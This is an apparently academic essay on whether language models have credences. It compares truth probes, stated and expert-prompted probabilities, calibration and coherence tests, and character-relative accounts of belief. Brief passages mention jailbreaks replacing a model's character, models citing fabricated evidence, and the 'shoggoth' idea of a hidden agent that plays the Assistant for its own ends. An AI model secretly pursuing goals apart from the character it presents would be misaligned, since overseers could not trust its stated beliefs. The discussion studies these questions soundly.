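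Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran the negation test on the output of Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label X, they asked separately whether the item's label was X and whether it was not X, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average when the probabilities were taken from the first word of the reply, and by 0.122 when the model stated them in writing. With the first-word method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. It also gave too little probability to the label not being X when the question listed the other two labels instead of using "not", so difficulty with negation can't fully explain the result.

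A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. If "Paris is in France" has probability 0.8 and "Proust was French" has 0.7, the probability of both can be at most 0.7. It must also be at least 0.5, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, on 50 English items, three of five models never gave a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts, while the other two made this error 5 and 10 percent of the time.

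Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a more demanding rule on current models. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 that a news source is careful. It also gives a report from that source a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then give the report

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Potash put records such as a source's past reports in the prompt and asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when the question was reworded.

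This is good evidence that the best current models can give nearly coherent answers, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence. But all seven models could reason before answering, and some of the items stated every probability needed for the calculation. A model that works out each answer correctly will be coherent even if it has no stored credence in the claim. Neither Potash nor Li and colleagues compared an expert prompt with an ordinary one.

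In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran a similar test on internal readings from 12 models. Their probes gave each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. They applied the probes to a statement P, another statement x that the probe did not classify as false, and the sentence "Given x, P". In the logic they used, this sentence can be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true can't exceed that of P.

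At most 0.21 percent of pairs satisfied all the conditions exactly, but the typical pair needed an adjustment of only 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about cities, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for definitions. The low rate of exact passes overstates the problem, because when x is almost certainly not false, the conditions require the readings of P and "Given x, P" to be almost identical, and the smallest error counts as a failure. The small adjustments are also weaker evidence that the readings behave like degrees of belief than they seem, because the researchers trained the probe to classify conditionals using labels from the same logic. Dies and colleagues caution against treating the readings as direct observations of a unique credence.

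Rewording causes larger problems. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) fitted truth probes to eight models and tested them on about eight paraphrases of each statement. The probes separated true statements from false ones about as well on the paraphrases as on the original statements, but for many facts the score varied between paraphrases with a standard deviation of up to about 0.5. A measure of overall ranking can hide this variation, since it may stay the same when scores rise for some statements and fall for others.

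### Calibration and the share of true statements

A probe's calibration depends on the statements used to train it. Suppose a probe is trained on equal numbers of true and false statements, is well calibrated on that mix, and gives a candidate answer 0.8. The odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so activations like these are four times as common among true statements as among false ones.

Now suppose the researcher uses the probe on multiple-choice questions where only one candidate in four is true. Before looking at the activations, the odds that a candidate is true are 1 to 3. The corrected odds are

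4 × 1/3 = 4/3,

and the corrected probability is 4/7, or about 0.57. In general,

corrected odds = probe's odds × (odds of truth in the new set / odds of truth in the training set).

The correction assumes that true statements produce the same kinds of activations in both sets, and that false statements do too. If the wrong options are unusually plausible, even 0.57 may be too high.

The scores of the other candidates also matter when exactly one can be true. If the other three each get 0.5, the four candidates have odds of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the leading candidate's probability is again 4/7. If the other three each get 0.2, each has odds of 0.25, and the leading candidate's probability rises to 4 / 4.75, or 0.84.

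The correction subtracts the same amount from every score before the probe turns it into a probability. It therefore changes the constant b but leaves the truth direction and the AUROC unchanged. A researcher could have got 0.57 without any correction by training the probe on a set in which one statement in four was true. So the number depends partly on the mix of true and false statements in the training set, much as the expert answer depends on the prompt.

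CCS is also biased toward certainty. *Does It Know?* extends the method with a third class, so the probe can label a statement true, false or uncertain, still without labelled training data. Setting the uncertain statements aside improved accuracy on the rest. The paper also introduces TYMES, a set of dated true and falsified facts from the news, which researchers can use to select events that happened after a model's training ended. This is a practical version of the question about the Milky Way. But a class for uncertainty doesn't provide a scale of credence, because it doesn't distinguish a claim with probability 0.4 from one with 0.6.

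### A comparison on forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared the calibration of a probe with that of a model's stated confidence. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was trained to predict news events. It made ten forecasts for each of 302 questions and stated how likely each forecast was to be right. Unlike the earlier truth probes, this one estimated the probability that the model's own forecast was right, using activations from late in the model's reasoning.

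The researchers measured expected calibration error. They grouped the forecasts by confidence and, for each group, found the gap between the average confidence and the share of forecasts that were right. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each in proportion to the size of its group. Suppose 60 forecasts have a confidence of 0.8 and 42 are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and 14 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

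| | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Calibration error | 0.044 | 0.093 |

The model's stated confidence and the probe ranked the forecasts almost equally well, but the probe's numbers were closer to the actual frequencies. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70 percent of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44 percent of the time. The stated confidences were poorly calibrated even though the prompt had promised to reward the model under a version of the reward scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein describe.

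Training on outcomes probably explains most of the probe's advantage here. The researchers fitted the probe to forecasts with known results, using a loss of −ln p for a correct forecast and −ln(1 − p) for an incorrect one. On average, this loss is lowest when p equals the true frequency. They did not fit the stated confidence to results. A rule that lowered stated confidence from 0.93 to 0.70 and from 0.75 to 0.44, and adjusted other values in the same way, would remove much of the error on similar questions without changing the order of the forecasts.

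The researchers did not try this on the forecasts, but they did in a separate mathematics test. The corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe in that test (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

Outcome labels alone do not guarantee good calibration. Another type of probe trained on the same outcomes remained overconfident. Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have chosen the layer and type of probe partly from results on the test questions, which would make the chosen probe look slightly better than it is.

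The labels do not explain every result in the study either. On GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, while the stated confidence had only 0.691. Rescaling the stated confidence would not close that gap. This model's activations therefore seem to contain information about its errors that is missing from its stated confidence, although the probe may have learned some of this from its labels.

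The probe's calibration error also rose on new kinds of question, from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera news. The stated confidence had larger errors on both, at 0.089 and 0.178. The prompts described the task and the scoring rule but did not mention a truthful expert, so the study compares the probe with an ordinary stated answer.

### Response to evidence

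Suppose a claim has a credence of 0.3 and a new premise is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 3/7 by 4 to give 12/7, so the credence should rise to 0.63. An irrelevant premise should leave the credence at 0.3.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether truth probes shift in this way on Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the probes' probability for each hypothesis alone, after a supporting or contradicting premise, after an unrelated premise, and after a premise with its letters replaced by random characters. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the hypothesis "The children are wet".

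The table gives average results for Llama-2-7B on school science questions. The two probes are logistic regressions at their most accurate layers. The last two columns give the error caused by irrelevant text as a multiple of the genuine premise's effect, so a value of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the reading as far as the premise did.

| Reading | Alone | Supporting premise | Contradicting premise | Random characters | Unrelated premise |
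|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Probe fitted without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Probe fitted with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

All three readings moved in the right direction on average. But random characters moved two of them, the output and the probe fitted without premises, about as much as genuine premises did. Fitting the probe to examples with premises roughly halved this problem, though the labels on those examples had taught it to respond to premises. Even this probe is far from passing the test, because irrelevant text should have no effect.

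The experiment also can't show whether the genuine premises had the right amount of influence. The researchers knew which way the reading for each hypothesis should move, but not by how much. They rescaled the probes to make them comparable, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.61 doesn't by itself mean that the probe weighted the evidence better.

The wording of a premise can affect a model's internal reading more than the premise's truth does. When Schouten and colleagues labelled a premise "incorrect", the label affected readings in the later layers of instruction-tuned OLMo more than it affected those in the base model. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with its own evaluation. If so, a user's false claim could shift the internal reading of everything that follows from it.

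Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence for forecasts by removing real news articles one at a time or adding a fabricated one. A probe's reading moved in the same direction as the model's stated confidence in 84 percent of cases, so the two readings respond to evidence in largely similar ways. They can also share mistakes, since the model used the fabricated evidence on 81 percent of the questions and cited it openly.

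Potash's items have exact correct probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from these by 0.34 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), or about 8 percentage points near a probability of 0.5, but differed from the model's own calculated answers by only 0.08. A model can therefore be coherent and still give the evidence too much or too little weight. A researcher could run the same test on a probe by reading its score for each claim after the same records, but no one seems to have reported doing so.

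### Uniformity and use

Probes keep some of their accuracy on new subjects, but often lose a good deal. When Mahaut and colleagues tested their probes on statements built from a different set of questions, the probes' scores on a ranking measure (where chance is 0.5) fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81. Part of the drop may be because the new questions were harder, since the models answered few of them correctly. Output readings have a similar problem. A threshold that Villuri and colleagues fitted under one phrasing often worked less well under another.

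There is better evidence that a model uses its internal truth directions than that it uses the reading from a truthful-expert prompt. ITI shows that shifting activations along some truth directions changes what a model writes. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13B toward the false end of a truth direction. The reading then fell, by at most about ten percentage points, for a hypothesis that followed from the premise, and rose for one that the premise contradicted. This suggests that the network uses the direction when it draws inferences. But they measured the effect along the same direction they had used for the shift, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answers would be.

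Dies and colleagues looked instead for a link between the stability of a claim's truth score and the model's behaviour. They paired claims that had similar truth scores but differed in stability, meaning how often the score stayed high in sentences of the form "Given x, P". When a simulated user repeatedly disagreed, the model's support for the less stable claims fluctuated more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. Most of these differences, taken individually, could be due to chance.

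An expert answer would pass the test of use if the model also acted on the probability it gave, for example by choosing the bet with the higher expected payoff at that probability. Kanaan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that models do this, since their warning improved the models' ratings but not their choice of actions.

In the table below, "ordinary answer" refers to output probabilities and stated confidence obtained without an expert prompt. Most of the tests on the output side use these measures.

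| Condition | Ordinary answer | Expert answer | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Passed on many settled facts; failed on common myths | Mixed: better than the ordinary answer in some studies, worse in others | Passed on simple facts, mostly with labelled training data |
| Coherence | Nearly passed by the best current models; failed by Qwen3.8-27B on negation | Not tested | CCS passes on negation by construction; other probes came close on conditionals but varied with paraphrase |
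| Uniformity | Partly failed: thresholds depend on phrasing | Not tested with a fixed prompt and threshold | Partly passed: works on new topics, but weakens on new datasets and can reverse in conversation |
| Use | Mixed: ratings and actions can differ | Not tested | Partly passed: shifting some directions changes answers |
| Calibration | Failed on forecasts (overconfident) | Failed in a test of three models with expert personas (overconfident) | Passed fairly well on familiar forecasts after training on outcomes; worse on new kinds of question |
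| Response to evidence | Right direction, but irrelevant text also has an effect; best current models fairly close to the correct amount | Not tested | Right direction, but irrelevant text also has an effect; correct amount not tested |

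## Which reading, if either, is the model's credence

Even if a reading passed all six tests, we still wouldn't know whose credence it was. Coherent, calibrated numbers could be the credence of the network or of the character it is playing, or they could be only an artifact of the probe that a researcher fitted to the network.

It is also unclear what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75 percent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject two ways of reading this as shorthand. It might mean only that the model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 as the next word, but researchers credit models with confidence about films and many other subjects, not just the next word. Or it might mean that the researcher has extracted a useful number, which could be well calibrated even if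 the model has no confidence in anything. But many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and they know that calibration doesn't guarantee this. Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, warn that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". The warning makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own that imitation could fail to match.

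Keeling and Street conclude that researchers mostly mean statements about a model's credence literally, but this doesn't show that the statements are true. On their account, a literal credence is a mental state that combines with an agent's preferences to cause its actions. Many economists use "credence" for a number that summarises a pattern of choices, but a researcher who meant that would study a model's choices rather than ask it for a percentage.

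This section compares four answers to the question. The first two are put together from the ways researchers use expert prompts and probes. Philosophers and AI researchers have published versions of the other two.

### The expert answer as the credence

Whatever a language model has learned about the world affects its behaviour only through its probabilities for the next word. An ordinary prompt may lead the model to use this knowledge to predict what mistaken people would say, while an expert prompt leads it to use the knowledge to answer what is true. The dialogue a novelist writes for a fool isn't evidence of what she thinks, so to find that out, you ask her directly. On this view, an expert prompt is the closest anyone can come to asking a model directly.

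But unlike the novelist, who answers as herself, the model answers as one more character. Except in special cases, the probability that an expert will say yes differs from the probability that the claim is true, and somebody has to choose the expert. Suppose two researchers want a model's credence that acupuncture relieves chronic back pain. One describes a specialist in clinical trials and gets, say, 0.3. The other describes an honest practitioner with thirty years' experience and gets 0.9. Both have described a truthful expert. To decide which number is the model's credence, they would have to agree on who understands back pain, which is close to the question they were asking the model.

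Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no prompt can avoid this, because anything included in the prompt or left out of it can influence the reply. They compare this to well-known experiments in which rewording a choice changed people's decisions. Some economists suspect that the subjects took the wording as evidence about the choice.

It is also hard to get a single number out of the reply. Suppose the expert's next word is "Yes" with probability 0.40, "Sure" with 0.10, "No" with 0.20, "Probably" with 0.25 and something irrelevant with 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting such probabilities into a credence:

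- **Take the probability of "Yes".** This gives 0.40, but it ignores "Sure", which means the same thing.
- **Add up all the words of agreement.** This gives 0.50. The words of disagreement get 0.20, so the two sides don't add up to 1.
- **Use the normalised probability.** This gives 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, but it throws away "Probably", which is as legitimate an answer as "Yes".

A rule that kept "Probably" would have to combine how likely the model is to produce the word with how much confidence the word expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do that. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how predictable the model's word choice is. If "Yes" is three times as likely as "No" at a temperature of 1, it is nine times as likely at 0.5, and its normalised probability rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature at the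 value used in training, usually 1. This removes the distortion but doesn't show that the resulting number is a credence.

A defender of the expert answer could test many descriptions of the speaker on questions with known answers, then use the most accurate one for the open questions. The choice would then depend on a track record and not on anyone's theory of expertise. This is a good reply for subjects such as weather forecasting, where there are plenty of results to check. It is much weaker for back pain, because whoever writes the answer key would have to take sides between the experts. It also makes the expert answer depend on labelled examples, which is a standard complaint against probes. And the speaker's record makes her answers a good guide to the truth, but it doesn't show that the model holds them.

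### The internal reading as the credence

An actor playing Othello says that Desdemona is unfaithful without believing it. His own beliefs stay the same from role to role, which is part of what makes them his. The internal reading was similarly stable in several of the persona experiments, where it still separated true statements from false ones while the model answered as someone who was wrong. The activations also come before the words and help to produce them, as a literal credence should.

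Some philosophers doubt that a network trained only to predict text could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think the arguments for this doubt rest on a mistake, because a system may track the truth in order to achieve something else. For example, an animal may keep track of where water is because it needs to drink. They argue that whether learning to predict text has given language models a similar state is largely an empirical question.

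Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, come fairly close to this second position. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, including informational, causal and structural theories. But they also examine dispositions to act, so they don't treat a probe's score by itself as a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wants researchers to use a system's mechanisms and behaviour together to interpret it in terms of beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities.

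A successful probe shows that activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information, so asking for more evidence is reasonable. If a student's handwriting gets neater when she is sure of an answer, a classifier trained on her exam papers could predict which answers were right, but her handwriting is not a belief. Keeling and Street add that a successful probe doesn't show which kind of attitude it has detected. If a model had desires that were stronger for true claims than for false ones, a probe could predict truth from their strength. The model might also have beliefs that don't come in degrees, and then it would have no credences.

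Levinstein and Herrmann have a separate objection to the probe's numbers. Training penalises the probe, but not the model, for reporting bad probabilities. A network might have only two internal states for statements, A and B. If 90 percent of the labelled statements that produce A are true, and 20 percent of those that produce B are, a well-trained probe will report 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The 0.9 is a fact about the labelled examples, and nothing in the network corresponds to it. The labels also determine which direction the probe finds, so the researcher's idea of truth affects the internal reading much as their idea of expertise affects the expert answer.

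Intervention experiments provide the best reply to the objection that a model may not use its truth directions, because shifting activations along some of them changed what the model wrote. Researchers need labels to find these directions, but the directions can exist without the labels. Similarly, doctors can find the brain activity that accompanies pain by asking volunteers when something hurts, though the activity doesn't depend on their asking. The labels must still identify the right property, however, and uncontroversial facts can't distinguish truth from what most people believe, since most people believe those facts.

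A defender could also give the probe a scale without labels, by offering the model a choice between a bet on some claim and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn, then varying the share of red balls. If the model is indifferent between the two bets at 70 percent red whenever the probe's raw score for the claim is 1.6, then a score of 1.6 means a credence of 0.7. This would answer the objection about A and B, because the number would come from the model's own choices. But the model makes those choices in words, while playing some character, and another character might bet differently.

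### Credence as relative to a character

Both answers so far assume that there is a single believer behind all the characters a model can voice. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) instead argue that a network learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users mostly talk to. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

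If they are right, a model's credence depends on which character is meant, just as the time on Earth depends on the place. In everyday use people mean the default Assistant's credence, much as someone who asks the time usually means the local time.

Supporters of this approach disagree about how real a character's beliefs are. Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles so that we can use everyday psychological words for them without ascribing human characteristics they lack. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory thread of one conversation. In passages quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. By this standard, Chalmers says, even a robot vacuum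 cleaner with a map has some quasi-beliefs. He deliberately leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further and argue that characters plausibly have real beliefs. Their conclusion depends on interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which they don't try to prove. It holds that something has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly, in a way that lower-level descriptions can't match.

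By itself, this standard seems to give minds to too many characters. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen by thinking about what she wants. But he can predict her just as well by thinking about what Roberta wants and how Roberta imagines the queen, and this also helps him predict Roberta when she stops playing to argue about the rules. The two players' minds explain the game at least as well as four minds would, so there is no need to give the queen her own.

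Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no Roberta behind it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, and the model continued them as though they were part of a data file for a programming notebook. Keeling and Street take results like this to show that the network has no coherent psychology apart from the character, which leaves the character as the best candidate for a mind. They also distinguish the character from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can test their theories of a chatbot character against what it says next, but two castaways would have no reason to agree on what Wilson thinks.

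Another result from Marks and colleagues fits this picture less easily. They wrote a message in which a user promised the Assistant a task it liked if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails, and they cut the message off just before the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the words the model wrote for the user. If a character's beliefs can also affect what the model writes for other characters, those beliefs may not belong only to that character.

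Congdon objects that a model's "quasi-beliefs" are too easy to change. They invert as soon as a user tells the model to act as a villain, and he argues that anything a single prompt can invert is better described as a prediction that depends on context. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) explains chatbots in terms of make-believe. A character's beliefs would then be like Sherlock Holmes's address, which is his in the stories but doesn't belong to any real person in London.

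The obvious reply to Congdon is that a new prompt can bring in a new believer, in which case two believers disagree and neither has changed its mind. Keeling and Street allow that a character may survive a gradual change of outlook over a conversation, while a sudden change, such as one caused by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions), may replace it with another character. The reply is fair, but if the villain and the Assistant are separate believers, neither one's credence is the model's, unless "the model" just means the Assistant.

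The knowledge that goes into writing the characters is harder to describe. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have made the same mistake. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what the author takes to be true. Marks and colleagues do this themselves when they suggest that an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the network doesn't know the answer. They even refer to the network's credence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

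Someone who thinks that only characters have beliefs could reply that the network is more like a library, which holds information without believing it. Marks and colleagues leave this open. They describe a range of possibilities, from a network that only runs the simulation, as an operating system runs programs, to a "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. If there is such an agent, the Assistant's credence could differ completely from that of the system producing it.

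### No single credence

A language model may have no single state that should be called its credence. A person, for comparison, might sincerely say that flying is safer than driving and still grip the armrests during take-off. Her statement is a good guide to what she would advise a friend, but her grip is a better guide to whether she will take the train next time. It isn't clear that one number could predict both her advice and her choice.

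Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs we attribute to one another in everyday life from the states of belief that some cognitive scientists posit inside the mind, which help to drive behaviour. Curry argues that each can occur without the other, as with the colours we see and the physical properties of objects, and that we shouldn't treat them as the same thing. Curry was not writing about language models, but we can easily extend the distinction to them. The model's answers would be evidence about the beliefs we attribute to a character, and probes would be evidence about states of belief inside the model. A difference between the two readings would then be unsurprising, because they would measure different things.

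On a more sceptical version, models may have credences but nobody can yet tell. The other two claims in Keeling and Street's 2024 paper support this. One is that credences plausibly exist in language models, although the evidence is inconclusive. They consider a model that moves around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. The model might be able to do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, or because it has learned statistical patterns in how people write about space.

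Finally, they claim that even if models have credences, current methods of questioning may not track them. A reported percentage comes from random sampling, so the same model might have given a different figure on another occasion. Asking many times reveals the whole spread of answers, but no one has identified a mechanism that would make the spread reflect a credence rather than the many other things that affect the choice of words. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

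This sceptical argument may rule out too much. People also give different answers when a question is reworded, and their probabilities are often incoherent, but we don't usually conclude that they have no degrees of belief. Early thermometers disagreed even though temperature is real, so disagreement between instruments is a poor reason to deny that there is something to measure.

The comparison with people is only partly convincing. What people say, bet on and do usually agrees well enough for us to predict one from another, and the same person does all three. With a language model, a short change to the prompt can reverse what it says on a whole subject. Physicists eventually found a single quantity that explained the readings of all good thermometers, and researchers might still find something similar in language models, so the claim that there is no single credence should be held provisionally.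 Showing that models have mental states of some kind would not settle which state is the credence. People who explain the success of models by their mental states, whom Dung and Thormann (2026) call "inflationists", could still disagree about that.

### The astronomer who says that the Sun circles the Earth

Suppose a user tells a model to play a Ptolemaic astronomer, who believes that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The model says that the Sun circles the Earth, but a probe scores the claim at 0.05. When prompted in a separate conversation to answer as a truthful modern expert, the model gives the claim 0.01. In a second case, everything is the same except that the probe's score matches the role, at 0.95. These numbers are invented, but researchers have seen both patterns with other characters and claims.

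| Position | The probe gives 0.05 | The probe gives 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The expert answer is the credence | The credence is 0.01, whatever the model says in the role | Still 0.01 |
| The internal reading is the credence | The credence is 0.05, and the model is saying something it doesn't believe | The credence is 0.95, so the model has changed its mind for the length of the role, or else the probe has stopped working |
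| Credence is relative to a character | The astronomer believes the claim and the default Assistant doesn't | The same |
| Different states share the work | One state guides the speech and another keeps the fact | One state may do both jobs in this conversation |
| The evidence leaves the matter open | The readings conflict, and nothing shows which of them tracks a credence | The words and the probe agree, but both may be following the prompt |

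A supporter of the expert answer has to explain why the astronomer doesn't count as the expert. Ptolemy was a careful observer and one of the best astronomers of his time, so a prompt for a rigorous expert on the heavens in the year 150 would describe him well. To get 0.01, the researcher has to ask for a modern expert, and so has already decided that modern astronomy is better. The track record of modern astronomy easily justifies that decision, but a similar decision about back pain would be much harder to justify.

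The second case adds a different difficulty, because neither the model's words nor the probe's reading in this conversation indicates a credence of 0.01. The supporter would have to say that a credence is a disposition to give a certain answer if asked properly. That is reasonable for people, since someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is in France, but it is stranger for a model that is currently defending the opposite claim.

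The internal reading handles the first case easily, because the model is like the actor playing Othello. In the second case, if the probe still measures the model's credence, the model has come to believe in the Ptolemaic system because a user asked it to play a part. If the probe has failed, the researcher can try fitting a new one to labelled statements under the astronomer prompt. Success would show that the network still has the information but now encodes it along a different direction. But if defenders of the internal reading blame the probe after every reversal, no reversal can count against their view. And if each character needs its own probe, the internal reading is no longer independent of the speaker, and that independence was what made it attractive.

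The character view explains the second case well, because the words and the activations both fit the astronomer. In the first case, something in the network still marks the claim as false. This resembles the case of the author who knows that water doesn't boil at 50°C, so supporters of the view have to explain why the author's state isn't a belief.

It is also unclear whether this astronomer has any beliefs. Keeling and Street say that a bare instruction such as "You are a pirate" may not create a character with beliefs, because the instruction and the model's text prediction are enough to explain the pirate talk. A one-line astronomer may be no different. One test is to ask whether Venus, seen close up, could ever look like a full disc. In Ptolemy's system it can't, because Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun. If the model works this out in the role, sticks to it when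 the user objects and keeps its later answers consistent with it, treating the astronomer as a believer helps to predict what it will say. The historical figures that Sturgeon and colleagues created by fine-tuning would often have failed this test, since they abandoned most of their outdated claims when challenged. If the astronomer does the same, then on the character view nobody in the conversation believes that the Sun circles the Earth.

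The idea that different states control different behaviour fits both cases only because it makes no predictions about them. To make it testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance what each state controls. They might predict that, in the first case, the state behind the astronomer's speech determines what he tells a sailor about the sky, while the state that the probe reads determines what he writes when the user asks him, still in character, for a computer program that plots the planets. If the program put the Sun at the centre, they could claim that the second state had its own effect on behaviour.
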